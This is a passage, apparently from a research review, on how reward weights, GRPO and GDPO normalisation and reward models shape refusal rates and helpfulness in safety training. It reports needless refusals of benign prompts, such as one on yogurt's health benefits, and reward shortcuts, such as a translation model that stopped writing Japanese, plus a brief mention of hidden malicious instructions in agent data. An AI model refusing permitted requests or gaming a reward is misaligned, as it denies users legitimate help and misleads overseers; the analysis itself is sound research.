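Changing the judge can reverse a comparison between methods. For Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o rated Reward Soup and Safe RLHF the most harmless of the five methods that Liang and colleagues tested. Perspective API, Google Jigsaw's tool for estimating toxicity, rated them the most harmful, with scores of 0.066 and 0.069 against about 0.05 for the others. For Mistral 7B, Perspective API rated the same two methods the least harmful. A toxicity score depends heavily on wording, so it may not reflect whether a response would help someone cause harm.

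Human participants in the same study preferred the preference-vector model's answers in 77.5% of helpfulness comparisons, against 31.8% for Safe RLHF. For harmlessness, the figures were 52.2% and 55.0%. These results broadly agree with GPT-4o's, but they came from ten question sets with five questions of each kind. The evaluation supports the claim that the vector model was more helpful than Safe RLHF on these prompts, but it is too small to reveal much about rare unsafe answers.

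Many evaluations also use reward models trained on data closely related to the policy's training data. Liang and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, used the Safe RLHF evaluators on policies trained on Safe RLHF preferences. If the original labels were biased towards needless caution, the policy and the evaluator could both learn that bias, and the trade-off would look better than it was. The best weights that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found, 0.5 for sampling and 0.6 for reinforcement learning, similarly depend on a larger reward model.

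Differences between training runs add further uncertainty. Liang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with three random seeds and compared the directions of the parameter changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarities were 0.999 for DPO, but only 0.257 for helpfulness and 0.208 for harmlessness with PPO. Different parameters can produce similar behaviour, so the refusal rates may not have varied as much. But the low PPO similarities make a PPO sweep with one run per weight harder to trust, and Dai and colleagues describe no repeated runs for their seven weights.

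The policies in these weight experiments had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The Llama 3 results suggest that larger models can more easily tell harmful requests from borderline ones, so a wider range of weights would give high refusal rates on the first and low rates on the second. The results also imply that developers should not copy a weight or data mixture from a small model to a much larger one.

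A researcher could measure the relationship directly by training models with several random seeds at each reward weight and counting how often they refuse matched harmful and benign prompts. Safe answers would need to be counted separately from refusals. One set of runs could hold the KL coefficient fixed, as in the theoretical formula, and another could hold the KL distance from the starting model fixed. Comparing the two sets would show how much of the effect came from moving further from the starting model.

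Such a test would also need more prompts than many benchmarks provide. In the earlier invented example, doubling the harmlessness weight from 1 to 2 raised refusal of the benign prompt from 0.2% to 1.5%. With one reply to each of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, those rates would produce an average of 0.5 refusals before the change and 3.75 after it. A single run could easily miss the increase, even though it would mean 13,000 extra refusals per million similar requests.

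## Why the stated weight may differ from the effective weight

A weight sweep labels each run with the number that multiplied a reward. Many training algorithms rescale rewards before updating the model, so the same number can have different effects on different prompts and at different points in a run. Much of this rescaling comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and its variants.

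### How group normalisation discards information

GRPO scores each response against the others sampled for the same prompt. If $R_i$ is the weighted total reward for response $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less likely, and its size determines by how much. If every response in the group has the same total reward, all the advantages are zero and the rewards for that prompt have no effect on training.

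Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences in total reward. In the earlier example with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, there are six possible pairs of totals, ignoring order. Liu and colleagues showed that GRPO reduces these to two outcomes: about (−0.71, 0.71) if the totals differ and (0, 0) if they are equal. So when the other response is unhelpful and harmful, a response that is both helpful and harmless is reinforced no more strongly than one that is only harmless.

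GDPO avoids this by normalising the rewards separately:

$$A_i=w_H\,\frac{H_i-\mathrm{mean}(H)}{\mathrm{std}(H)}+w_S\,\frac{S_i-\mathrm{mean}(S)}{\mathrm{std}(S)}$$

It then normalises the results once more across the whole batch of prompts.

GDPO does not recover all the lost information. Suppose the two rewards have equal weights, two refusals each score 1 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness, and a harmful answer scores 0 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness. All three responses have the same total, so GRPO makes no update. GDPO makes no update either, because the advantages from the two rewards are exact opposites and cancel. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages for this pattern, but that is true only of each reward separately.

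### One weight on two kinds of prompt

The two invented prompts from the theoretical discussion show what normalisation could do to refusals. Refusing the harmful prompt loses 2 points of helpfulness and gains 4 points of harmlessness. Refusing the benign one loses 3 and gains 1. Let $p$ be the policy's current probability of refusing. In a large group, the standard deviation of the total reward is $|\Delta H+w\Delta S|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the gap between the two replies by this leaves

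$$\pm\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

with the same sign as $\Delta H+w\Delta S$. The size of the gap has cancelled, so the weight determines only which reply wins. On the benign prompt, refusal and compliance tie at $w=3$. At $w=2.9$ GRPO pushes the policy towards answering, and at $w=3.1$ it pushes equally hard towards refusing. Without normalisation, the ideal refusal rates at these weights would be about 8% and 12% for $\beta=0.5$ and a starting rate of 10%.

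GDPO has a different effect. The helpfulness gap becomes $-1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and the harmlessness gap becomes $+1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so with a helpfulness weight of 1 the combined gap is

$$\frac{w-1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

In this simple case, normalising each reward removes the original score gaps, so the harmful and benign prompts both switch from compliance to refusal at the same weight, $w=1$. No single weight then favours refusing the harmful prompt and answering the benign one, whereas any weight between 0.5 and 3 does so when the raw rewards are added.

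Real groups contain more than two distinct replies, which weakens the effect. A careful answer that scores well on both rewards would still do well under GDPO. However, *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of the problem, in which GDPO in effect divides each weight by that reward's standard deviation on the prompt. Suppose all the sampled answers to a benign question are safe, and the standard deviation is 0.05 for their harmlessness scores and 1 for their helpfulness scores. At equal stated weights, a point of harmlessness then counts 20 times as much as a point of helpfulness. A tiny change in the harmlessness score caused by an alarming word could matter as much as a large difference in helpfulness.

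This reweighting matters mainly for continuous scores, such as those from most reward models. With four responses and a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is always 0.50 or 0.58 unless all the scores are the same.

Olaleye and colleagues also explain why neither method is correct in every case. If a developer means the weights to apply to raw rewards, adding the rewards before normalising preserves the ratio of the weights. Normalising first makes the weights apply to how each response scores relative to the others in its group, so a harmlessness weight of 2 means something different in each method.

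Some variants of GRPO subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, which preserves the size of the gaps between rewards. Liu and colleagues tried this when training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools. The model scored 0% on the required output format, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO and 81% for GDPO.

### Unequal spread and negative correlation

Adding rewards before normalising can let the more variable reward dominate. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives the correlation between each reward and the GRPO advantage. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising each reward separately makes both correlations 0.71.

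In one experiment, a small Llama model was trained with GRPO to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese, since a simple English paraphrase could score 0.99 for readability. A judge preferred its translations to the starting model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a model trained with separately normalised rewards. Refusing could be a similar shortcut if harmlessness scores varied much more than helpfulness scores, but this experiment did not test that.

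Correlation also affects the denominator. The variance of the total reward is

$$\mathrm{Var}(H+wS)=\sigma_H^2+w^2\sigma_S^2+2w\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_S$$

where $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards and $\rho$ is their correlation. Helpfulness and harmlessness can be negatively correlated, since a refusal often gains on one and loses on the other. With unit variances, equal weights and a correlation of −0.65, the variance is $1+1-1.3=0.7$ and the standard deviation is about 0.84. Without correlation, the standard deviation would be 1.41. GRPO therefore turns the same difference in total reward into an advantage about 1.7 times as large.

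GRPO's scaling factor is the same for every response to a prompt, as Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO*. It therefore doesn't change the relative weights of the two rewards on that prompt, but it does change how much the prompt matters compared with others. When the rewards conflict, the responses' total rewards tend to be close together, and GRPO enlarges these small differences so that they have as much influence as the larger differences on other prompts.

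Negative correlation between the two rewards also increases the effect of scoring errors. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, warn that negative covariance can push the denominator towards zero and amplify noise. Suppose independent errors account for 4% of the variance of each reward. Their share of the total reward's variance is also 4% if the rewards are uncorrelated, but it rises to 11% at a correlation of −0.65 and 80% at −0.95. At −0.95, random errors would largely determine which replies the training encouraged.

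GDPO can produce smaller advantages on prompts where the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards conflict, because its final step divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch. Suppose the rewards have a correlation of −0.65 on half the prompts and +0.65 on the other half. After GDPO normalises each reward separately, their sums have standard deviations of 0.84 and 1.82. The final step preserves this ratio, so advantages on the conflicting prompts are typically less than half as large as on the others. GRPO would make the typical sizes equal. Switching to GDPO could therefore reduce the influence of the prompts where the choice between refusing and answering is closest, even if the stated weights stayed the same.

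When two rewards are negatively correlated and one varies much more than the other, the apparent influence of the less variable reward can reverse. If harmlessness scores vary three times as much as helpfulness scores and the correlation between them is −0.65, the formula from Ichihara and colleagues gives a correlation with the GRPO advantage of 0.95 for harmlessness and −0.38 for helpfulness. More helpful responses would tend to receive lower advantages, even though both stated weights are positive and equal. At this correlation, the reversal begins when harmlessness scores vary about 1.54 times as much as helpfulness scores.

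Correcting for correlation can also distort the weights. Olaleye and colleagues tested a method that removes the correlations between rewards before applying the weights. If two rewards are positively correlated and have unequal weights, this can give the less important one a negative effective weight. For weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics experiment where the rewards for correct answers and correct format were almost identical, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. On tool calling with three or four rewards, the method achieved a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, but slightly lower accuracy on new examples.

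### Lowering the weight on an easier objective

GDPO usually gave better results than GRPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments. For example, it raised the 1.5B model's average tool-calling accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% over five runs. They did not measure refusals, but in one mathematics experiment they tested how well a stated weight controls behaviour.

The researchers trained a 7B reasoning model to solve mathematics problems in no more than 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and set the weight on length to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the share of responses over the limit changed by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO, and it did not always rise as the weight fell. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share with both methods.

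Liu and colleagues say this happens because shortening an answer is much easier than solving the problem. In a similar run with a 1.5B model, the length reward reached almost its maximum within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while correctness initially fell. Normalisation probably contributed too. Once all 16 responses to a problem are within the limit, GDPO's normalised length reward is zero, whatever its weight. If only one response exceeds the limit, its normalised score is −3.75, so halving the weight still leaves a large penalty of about −1.9.

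The final normalisation across the batch can also change the size of updates during training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that, for a single reward, this step multiplies the advantages by $\sqrt{B/M}$ when only $M$ of the $B$ prompts in a batch produce responses with different scores. If only a quarter of the prompts do, the advantages double. In refusal training, a model might learn to always refuse some prompts and always answer others. The borderline prompts that still produced both refusals and answers could then receive larger updates, even though the developer had changed nothing.

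Liu and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward to give credit for length only if the answer was also correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and overlong responses from 2.1% to 29.2%. Under this reward, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses with both methods, so the weight had a more predictable effect.

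For refusals, the direct equivalent would be to give harmlessness credit only to helpful replies. This could discourage needless refusals of benign prompts, but it would remove the reward for refusing harmful ones. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) therefore uses a reward that prioritizes safety on harmful prompts but combines safety, utility and honesty on benign ones. The benign-prompt reward includes a minimum, so that a very high safety score cannot make up for a useless reply. A developer using this approach must know which training prompts are harmful, but no longer needs one weight to suit both kinds.

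### Weights that change during training

Some methods deliberately change the weights during training. The Lagrange multiplier in Safe RLHF does so to meet a limit on average harm. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, set no such limit. Their main method adjusts each weight according to how training on that objective affects all of them:

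$$w_i\leftarrow\frac{w_i\,e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\eta I_k/\mu}},\qquad I_i=\Big\langle\nabla J_i,\ \sum_k\nabla J_k\Big\rangle$$

Here $\nabla J_i$ is the gradient of objective $i$, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would improve that objective fastest. The ratio $\eta/\mu$ controls how quickly the objectives' weights change. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or points in the same direction as the others. Lu and colleagues interpret a large gradient as a sign that the model still has much to learn about that objective.

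One study trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, starting with equal weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity and adjusting them during training. The weight on conciseness quickly fell from 0.33 to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, whose weight kept rising. This fits the finding that models learn to write shorter answers quickly. With GRPO, adjusting the weights matched the best fixed-weight accuracy, 83.6%, while using an average of 650 tokens instead of 831. These figures are averages over the checkpoints with the best trade-offs in each run. With REINFORCE, adjusting the weights improved all three objectives, but with RLOO, the best fixed-weight run was slightly more accurate.

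Lu and colleagues also tried keeping the chosen weights and multiplying the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor rises when a new checkpoint improves on the best trade-offs found so far. It is the same for every response in a training step, so it can't change the balance between objectives. In standard GRPO it should have almost no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. The gains they report for this version with GRPO, such as accuracy rising from 83.2% to 85.0%, may therefore reflect differences between runs.

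These experiments did not measure refusals. A further test, on database code, rewarded accuracy and resistance to attack, neither of which requires the model to decline anything. If refusing were an easy way to earn the harmlessness reward, the weight on that reward might fall quickly, as the weight on conciseness did. But the rule could also raise it. If the helpfulness gradient has length 1, the harmlessness gradient has length 2, and their cosine similarity is −0.65, the influence values are 2.7 for harmlessness and −0.3 for helpfulness. With $\eta/\mu=0.1$, one update moves equal weights to 0.57 for harmlessness and 0.43 for helpfulness, and five such updates would give harmlessness a weight of 0.82. The rule has no target for harm or refusals that would stop the shift.

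Lu and colleagues also found limited gains with two other models, whose accuracy consistently fell as their answers became shorter. Adjusting the weights cannot remove a conflict if a model cannot improve on both objectives at once. Borderline requests could pose the same problem if the model cannot write an answer that is both useful and safe.

### Tests with helpfulness and harmlessness rewards

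A direct comparison of the two kinds of normalisation on these rewards comes from a different group, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B on prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset, using one reward model for usefulness and another for harmlessness. The same reward models then scored replies to three sets of prompts. The averages across these sets were:

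| Model and method | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO | 5.17 | 6.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GDPO | 5.22 | 6.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 4.87 | 5.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GDPO | 5.06 | 6.14 |

For Llama, GDPO slightly raised usefulness and lowered harmlessness on all three sets. This is consistent with a small shift in effective weight towards usefulness, although the differences are small enough that variation between runs could also explain them. For Qwen, both scores rose on all three sets, so a change in balance alone is unlikely to explain the result. The experiment measured reward scores but not refusals, and most Alpaca prompts are ordinary instructions that give a model little reason to refuse.

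Liu, Liu and colleagues also tested a filter that discards any response scoring above its group's average on one reward and below it on the other. The filter gave the best overall average for both models, 5.81 for Llama and 5.70 for Qwen. It would discard many refusals, because they are more harmless and less useful than the average reply, and many harmful answers too. Training would then not directly encourage or discourage those responses. Each remaining response is at or above average on both rewards, or at or below average on both, so changing the weights can affect how strongly training encourages a response, but not whether it does.

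Hu and colleagues provide related evidence from AI agents trained to complete tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. An agent can protect itself by avoiding its tools, but then it fails the user's task, much like a chatbot that refuses too often. The rewards for completing tasks and resisting attacks had equal weights in every run. On a separate benchmark, ordinary GRPO reduced a 7B Qwen model's success on tasks without an attack from 64.75% to 30.00%. A version that kept the same summed reward but replaced the standard deviation with a measure based only on correlations achieved 59.75%.

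The gap was much smaller for the other two models, and GRPO did better by one task out of 21 for the 7B model on the benchmark related to the training data. Hu and colleagues did not include GDPO in the agent tests. They also did not count refusals, so the lost successes may have had causes other than excessive caution. Still, the large drop for one model occurred with equal stated weights, and changing only the denominator avoided most of it.

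## What separate reward scores reveal

An average reward can rise while a model gets worse at part of its task, as happened with the PPO models that Liang and colleagues trained. A developer who still has the separate rewards can look for such problems by examining each one as well as the total.

### How to inspect the components

A researcher chooses a fixed set of prompts, separates harmful requests from benign ones that only look alarming, and samples several responses to each prompt from checkpoints saved during training. Both reward models score every response before weighting or normalisation. The researcher also labels each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

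The mean of each reward for each type of prompt shows where the model is gaining or losing reward. The spread of each reward across responses to the same prompt shows which one is likely to dominate after group normalisation. Rank agreement is the share of response pairs that both rewards put in the same order, which would be about half if the scores were unrelated. Comparing checkpoints shows when each of these measures began to change. Anthropic's researchers tracked separate scores during training.

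In an invented example, the two rewards have equal weights and half the prompts are harmful. A refusal always scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. An answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness on a harmful prompt, and 3 and 0 on a benign one. The table shows the average scores at an early checkpoint and a later one.

| Prompts | Refusals | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total |
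|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20% → 90% | 1.60 → 0.20 | −2.20 → 0.60 | −0.60 → 0.80 |
| Benign | 10% → 30% | 2.70 → 2.10 | 0.10 → 0.30 | 2.80 → 2.40 |
| All | 15% → 60% | 2.15 → 1.15 | −1.05 → 0.45 | 1.10 → 1.60 |

The total reward rises by half a point while helpfulness on benign prompts falls by 0.6. Average helpfulness across all prompts would not be enough to identify the problem, because it falls by a full point and 0.7 of that comes from refusing harmful requests, which the developer wanted.

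In the benign row, an answer has a total reward of 3 and a refusal has a total of 1, so the reward favours answering. The extra refusals have probably spread from the harmful prompts through shared parameters, and adding benign prompts to the training mix might reduce them. At a harmlessness weight of 4, however, a refusal would score 4 and an answer 3. The reward would favour refusing, and adding benign prompts would reinforce the refusals.

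This diagnosis requires scores for a refusal and an answer to the same prompt. Comparing the average score of all refusals with that of all answers can mislead, because the prompts a model refuses differ from those it answers, and Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable between prompts. If the model always answers a prompt, the researcher can write a refusal and score that.

### Two reward models that usually disagree

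Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, measured how closely two rewards agree in ranking responses, using a pair like those in many experiments that vary reward weights. The helpfulness and harmlessness scorers were GPT-2 large models, each trained on the corresponding half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparison data. They scored responses from a Llama 2 7B model that had been fine-tuned on examples but not yet trained on either reward.

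On HH-RLHF prompts, the two scorers ranked only 26.0% of response pairs in the same order, and the rank correlation between their scores was −0.652. On BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions, the figures were 26.1% and −0.657. Rewards for humour and helpfulness conflicted less, agreeing on 35.6% of pairs for BeaverTails and 38.3% for HH-RLHF. For summaries of Reddit posts, rewards for quality and faithfulness agreed on 43.6% of pairs, not far from chance.

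For these responses, then, the reply in a pair that scored as more harmless usually scored as less helpful. But in about a quarter of pairs, one reply scored better on both. Training can therefore still improve both rewards at once, at least until the policy has learned to produce such replies.

The low agreement could come almost entirely from the choice between answering and refusing, so it doesn't show that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in general. Suppose half of the responses are refusals, every refusal scores as more harmless and less helpful than every answer, and the two rewards are unrelated within each group. Half of all pairs then contain one refusal and one answer, and the rewards always rank these in opposite orders. They rank half of the remaining pairs in the same order, so overall agreement is 25% and the rank correlation is −0.75. These values are close to the measured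 ones, even though making an answer more helpful in this example would not make it less harmless. Lee and colleagues did not report agreement separately for refusals and answers.

They also do not specify whether the two responses in a pair answered the same prompt. If the prompts differed, some of the disagreement may come from the prompts. For example, a request for a weapon design might get detailed answers that score high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, while a greeting might get short replies that score the opposite way. The scores would then be negatively correlated even if both rewards ranked the replies to each prompt in the same order.

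### One policy at eleven weights

Lee and colleagues made these measurements to explain results from MAESTRO, their method for training one policy to follow many reward weights. The weights appear in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and PPO maximises the corresponding weighted sum of rewards. During training, an adversary draws the weights from a probability distribution and keeps shifting that distribution towards weights at which the policy earns the least reward. Changing the weights in the prompt then changes the trained policy's balance without further training.

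At eleven evenly spaced weightings on BeaverTails, the policy's average scores from the two reward models matched or beat those of models trained separately for each weighting. The comparison did not use refusal rates. The policy took about 9 GPU hours to train, compared with 102 for the eleven separate models.

In one published example, a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun, and the reply changes with the reward weights. With all the weight on helpfulness, the policy lists deer, ducks, bears and others. At equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it says only that it can't answer the question. The careful answer at equal weights fits the theoretical prediction that a safer form of compliance can delay refusal as the harmlessness weight rises. Lee and colleagues treat refusal as the correct response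 to BeaverTails prompts, but it seems unnecessary here, since hunting is legal in many places.

A clearer fault appeared on HH-RLHF, where policies at high harmlessness weights refused questions that carried no risk, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while a different harmlessness model, not used in training, gave them negative scores. A developer who checked only the first model's score would have seen it rise as intended.

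Scoring with new reward models also exposed a weakness in Rewards-in-Context, a competing method that fine-tunes a model to produce responses with stated target scores. Its range of trade-offs collapsed under the new scorers, while MAESTRO stayed ahead. Inspecting separate reward scores is therefore more informative when at least one comes from a scorer not used in training.

### Reward models trained on one objective or both

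The reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained make the yogurt result less surprising. They used six small language models, three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each one separately on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, and both together. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 54 reward models.

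On XSTest, each reward model compared an answer with a refusal. The harmlessness-only models preferred the answer on only 5.76% of safe prompts on average. The figure was 3.2% for GPT-2 large, which has the same architecture and data source as the harmlessness scorer in the MAESTRO experiments. The table below converts the average accuracies into the share of prompts on which each type of model preferred the refusal. The last column is Youden's $J$, in percentage points.

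| Training comparisons | Refusal preferred, unsafe prompts | Refusal preferred, safe prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 94.2% | 4.4 |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 8.6% | 2.9 |
| Both | 86.1% | 36.1% | 50.0 |

Neither kind of single-objective model usefully distinguished safe prompts from unsafe ones, because one kind nearly always chose the refusal and the other nearly always chose the answer. The models trained on both kinds of comparison distinguished the prompts far better, but they still chose the refusal for more than a third of the safe ones.

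These percentages show which reply scored higher, but not by how much. A harmlessness model could score refusal higher on every prompt and still be useful if the gap were much larger on harmful prompts. In the two-prompt example from the theory, refusal had the higher harmlessness reward on both prompts, yet any weight between 0.5 and 3 gave the right reply the higher total on each. Tanwar and Atanasova did not test whether adding the scores of their separate models would distinguish the prompts as well as joint training did.

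### How much joint training loses

Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise the drawbacks of joint training. The mixed models were generally less accurate than the single-objective ones on held-out comparisons of the kinds they had trained on. For SmolLM2, the drop in accuracy was about 6 percentage points at 135 million parameters, 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. The difference between the mixed models' refusal preferences on unsafe and safe XSTest prompts grew with size, from 36 points to 57 and then 66. A network with limited capacity may have to compromise between the two objectives where a larger one does not, as in the earlier analysis of linear networks with a narrow shared layer. The GPT-2 models did not show such a clear trend.

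To measure what joint training preserved, the researchers defined behavioural retention:

$$\text{Retention}=\frac{|C_{HS}\cap(C_H\cup C_S)|}{|C_H\cup C_S|}$$

Here $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ are the test items that the helpfulness-only, harmlessness-only and mixed models judged correctly. Retention is therefore the mixed model's accuracy on items that at least one single-objective model judged correctly. It averaged 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. It was 96% on a set of ordinary instruction-following comparisons and 87% on refusals of offensive requests, but only 24% on one set designed to catch superficially helpful answers.

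These averages probably overstate how many skills were lost. If the two single-objective models always choose opposite replies, one of them is right on every item, so the denominator includes every item and a model that chose at random would retain half of them. On LLMBar, which includes polished replies that don't follow the instructions, harmlessness-only models scored between 64% and 74% on the adversarial sets, and helpfulness-only models between 21% and 41%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training improves robustness to misleading replies. But the same harmlessness-only models chose the better reply on only 16% to 18% of items in two ordinary instruction-following sets. Both results would make sense if these models simply gave low scores to elaborate or eager replies, which happen to be wrong in the adversarial tests and right in the ordinary ones.

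Even when the mixed models chose the right reply, their scores were closer to zero than those of the single-objective models. Smaller gaps between scores reduce a reward's influence, so a developer who replaced a single-objective reward model with a mixed one might have to adjust the KL coefficient, even if both models ranked the replies identically.

### Neurons that serve both objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the source of the conflict in the models' neurons. A neuron is a small unit of the network, and its activation is the number it produces for a piece of text. For each reward model, they averaged each neuron's activation over text from that model's training objective and selected the 10% of neurons with the highest averages.

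About half of the neurons that appeared in either the helpfulness or the harmlessness set appeared in both. If the sets are equal in size, two-thirds of each set was shared. Random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer had an overlap of 30% by the same measure. Chance overlap was high, probably because the selected neurons clustered in the later layers, which left less room for random selections to differ.

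Tanwar and Atanasova tested the importance of these neurons by ablation, setting their activations to zero. In the harmlessness-only models, this reduced accuracy on harmlessness tasks by an average of 12 points and slightly increased it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness-only models, accuracy fell by 7 points on helpfulness tasks and rose by about 5 on harmlessness tasks. They conclude that the neurons support one objective and suppress the other.

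The same pattern could appear if ablation merely made the models guess. Guessing moves accuracy towards 50%, which raises it for a model that was nearly always wrong and lowers it for one that was nearly always right. On XSTest, the harmlessness-only models' accuracy fell to 71.2% on unsafe prompts and rose to 32.8% on safe ones, but their ability to distinguish the two kinds of prompt barely changed. On held-out comparisons from Anthropic's data, nine of the 18 combinations of architecture and objective ended within three points of 50%.

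Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Ablating neurons selected for only one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points on either. The shared group was probably about twice as large as each of the others, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

The XSTest results suggest that the groups also had different roles. Without the harmlessness-only neurons, the mixed models preferred refusal about 5 points less often on unsafe prompts and 6 points less often on safe ones. They still preferred it about 50 points more often on unsafe prompts than on safe ones, so the effect resembled slightly lowering the harmlessness weight. Without the shared neurons, that gap fell to 18 points. The shared neurons seem to help the models recognise when refusal is appropriate, so removing them to reduce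 the conflict could make the models' judgements worse.

Tanwar and Atanasova also used activation patching, copying the activations of shared neurons into the mixed model, first from a helpfulness-only model and then from a harmlessness-only one. A task scored +1 if both changes moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks, it was −0.04, compared with +0.09. The two objectives therefore appear to use some of the same neurons in incompatible ways when judging refusals, with little sign of this on ordinary helpfulness tasks. However, the measure counts a tiny change in accuracy the same as a large one.

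### Limits of the neuron evidence

The selection method finds strongly active neurons, but these may not be the ones that distinguish better replies from worse ones. In Tanwar and Atanasova's models, activations differed very little between preferred and rejected replies. The helpfulness and harmlessness models also started from the same pretrained network, so neurons that respond strongly to almost any text would probably appear in both sets. Comparing both sets with the pretrained network's most active neurons would show how much of the overlap came from reward training.

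The effect of ablation varied greatly between architectures. It lowered average accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 24 points in the harmlessness-only version of SmolLM2 1.7B, but had almost no effect in GPT-2 large. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros gave much less consistent results across seeds, so the researchers used zeros throughout. For the mixed SmolLM2 360M models, accuracy on held-out comparisons was 51% with zeros and 7% with averages. An accuracy of 7% means the models had almost completely reversed their preferences rather than guessing.

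GPT-2 dates from 2019, and all six models are far smaller than those developers now deploy. The researchers chose small models partly so that they could train every parameter, since methods that save compute by adjusting only some of them might have complicated the analysis. The shrinking performance loss from joint training in SmolLM2 suggests the interference they found may be weaker in larger reward models. The preference for needless refusal may be more persistent, because it also appears in reward models with 8 billion parameters.

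### Weights within the harmlessness reward

*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence from larger models. It divided harmlessness into ten rules, covering topics such as privacy, discrimination and toxic language, and trained ordinary single-score reward models on about 70,000 pairs from two safety preference datasets. On safe XSTest prompts, the Llama 3.1 8B model scored the answer above the refusal only 13.6% of the time, and the Llama 3 8B model did so 27.2% of the time. On unsafe prompts, both scored the refusal higher 99.3% of the time.

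Their own method gives each response ten scores and combines them. Llama 3 70B rated every response in the data on each rule, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model learned to predict those ratings. The weight on rule $k$ depends on the entropy $H_k$ of its ratings, which is low when most responses receive the same rating and high when the ratings spread evenly over the scale:

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

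The constant $\tau$, set to 2, controls how strongly entropy affects the weights. A rule with an entropy of 0.5 would have about 1.65 times the weight of one with an entropy of 1.5. Li and colleagues chose this formula because rules with lower entropy predicted human preferences more accurately. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on the other and −0.93 on the two combined, although each figure came from only ten rules.

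Entropy does not measure a rule's accuracy. A rule that rated every response 5 would have zero entropy and receive the largest weight but could not rank any responses, while a rule whose ratings were spread evenly over the scale could rank them all perfectly. The paper's theorem shows that training would give little weight to rules that do not rate correct responses higher than incorrect ones, but it does not show that high-entropy rules are usually of this kind. The observed correlation might not hold for other rules or another rater.

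The effect on needless refusal was still large in one test. A reward model built on Llama 3 8B preferred the answer on 42% of safe XSTest prompts when the ten rules had equal weights, and on 68.8% when they had entropy weights. Its accuracy on unsafe prompts stayed at 98.7%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same change of weights raised the figure for safe prompts only from 70.4% to 72.4%. Every component in both models was a safety rule, so a developer can change how a reward model treats benign requests without changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Two harmlessness rewards with the same overall weight may therefore have very different effects on refusals.

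### Comparing reward models with each other

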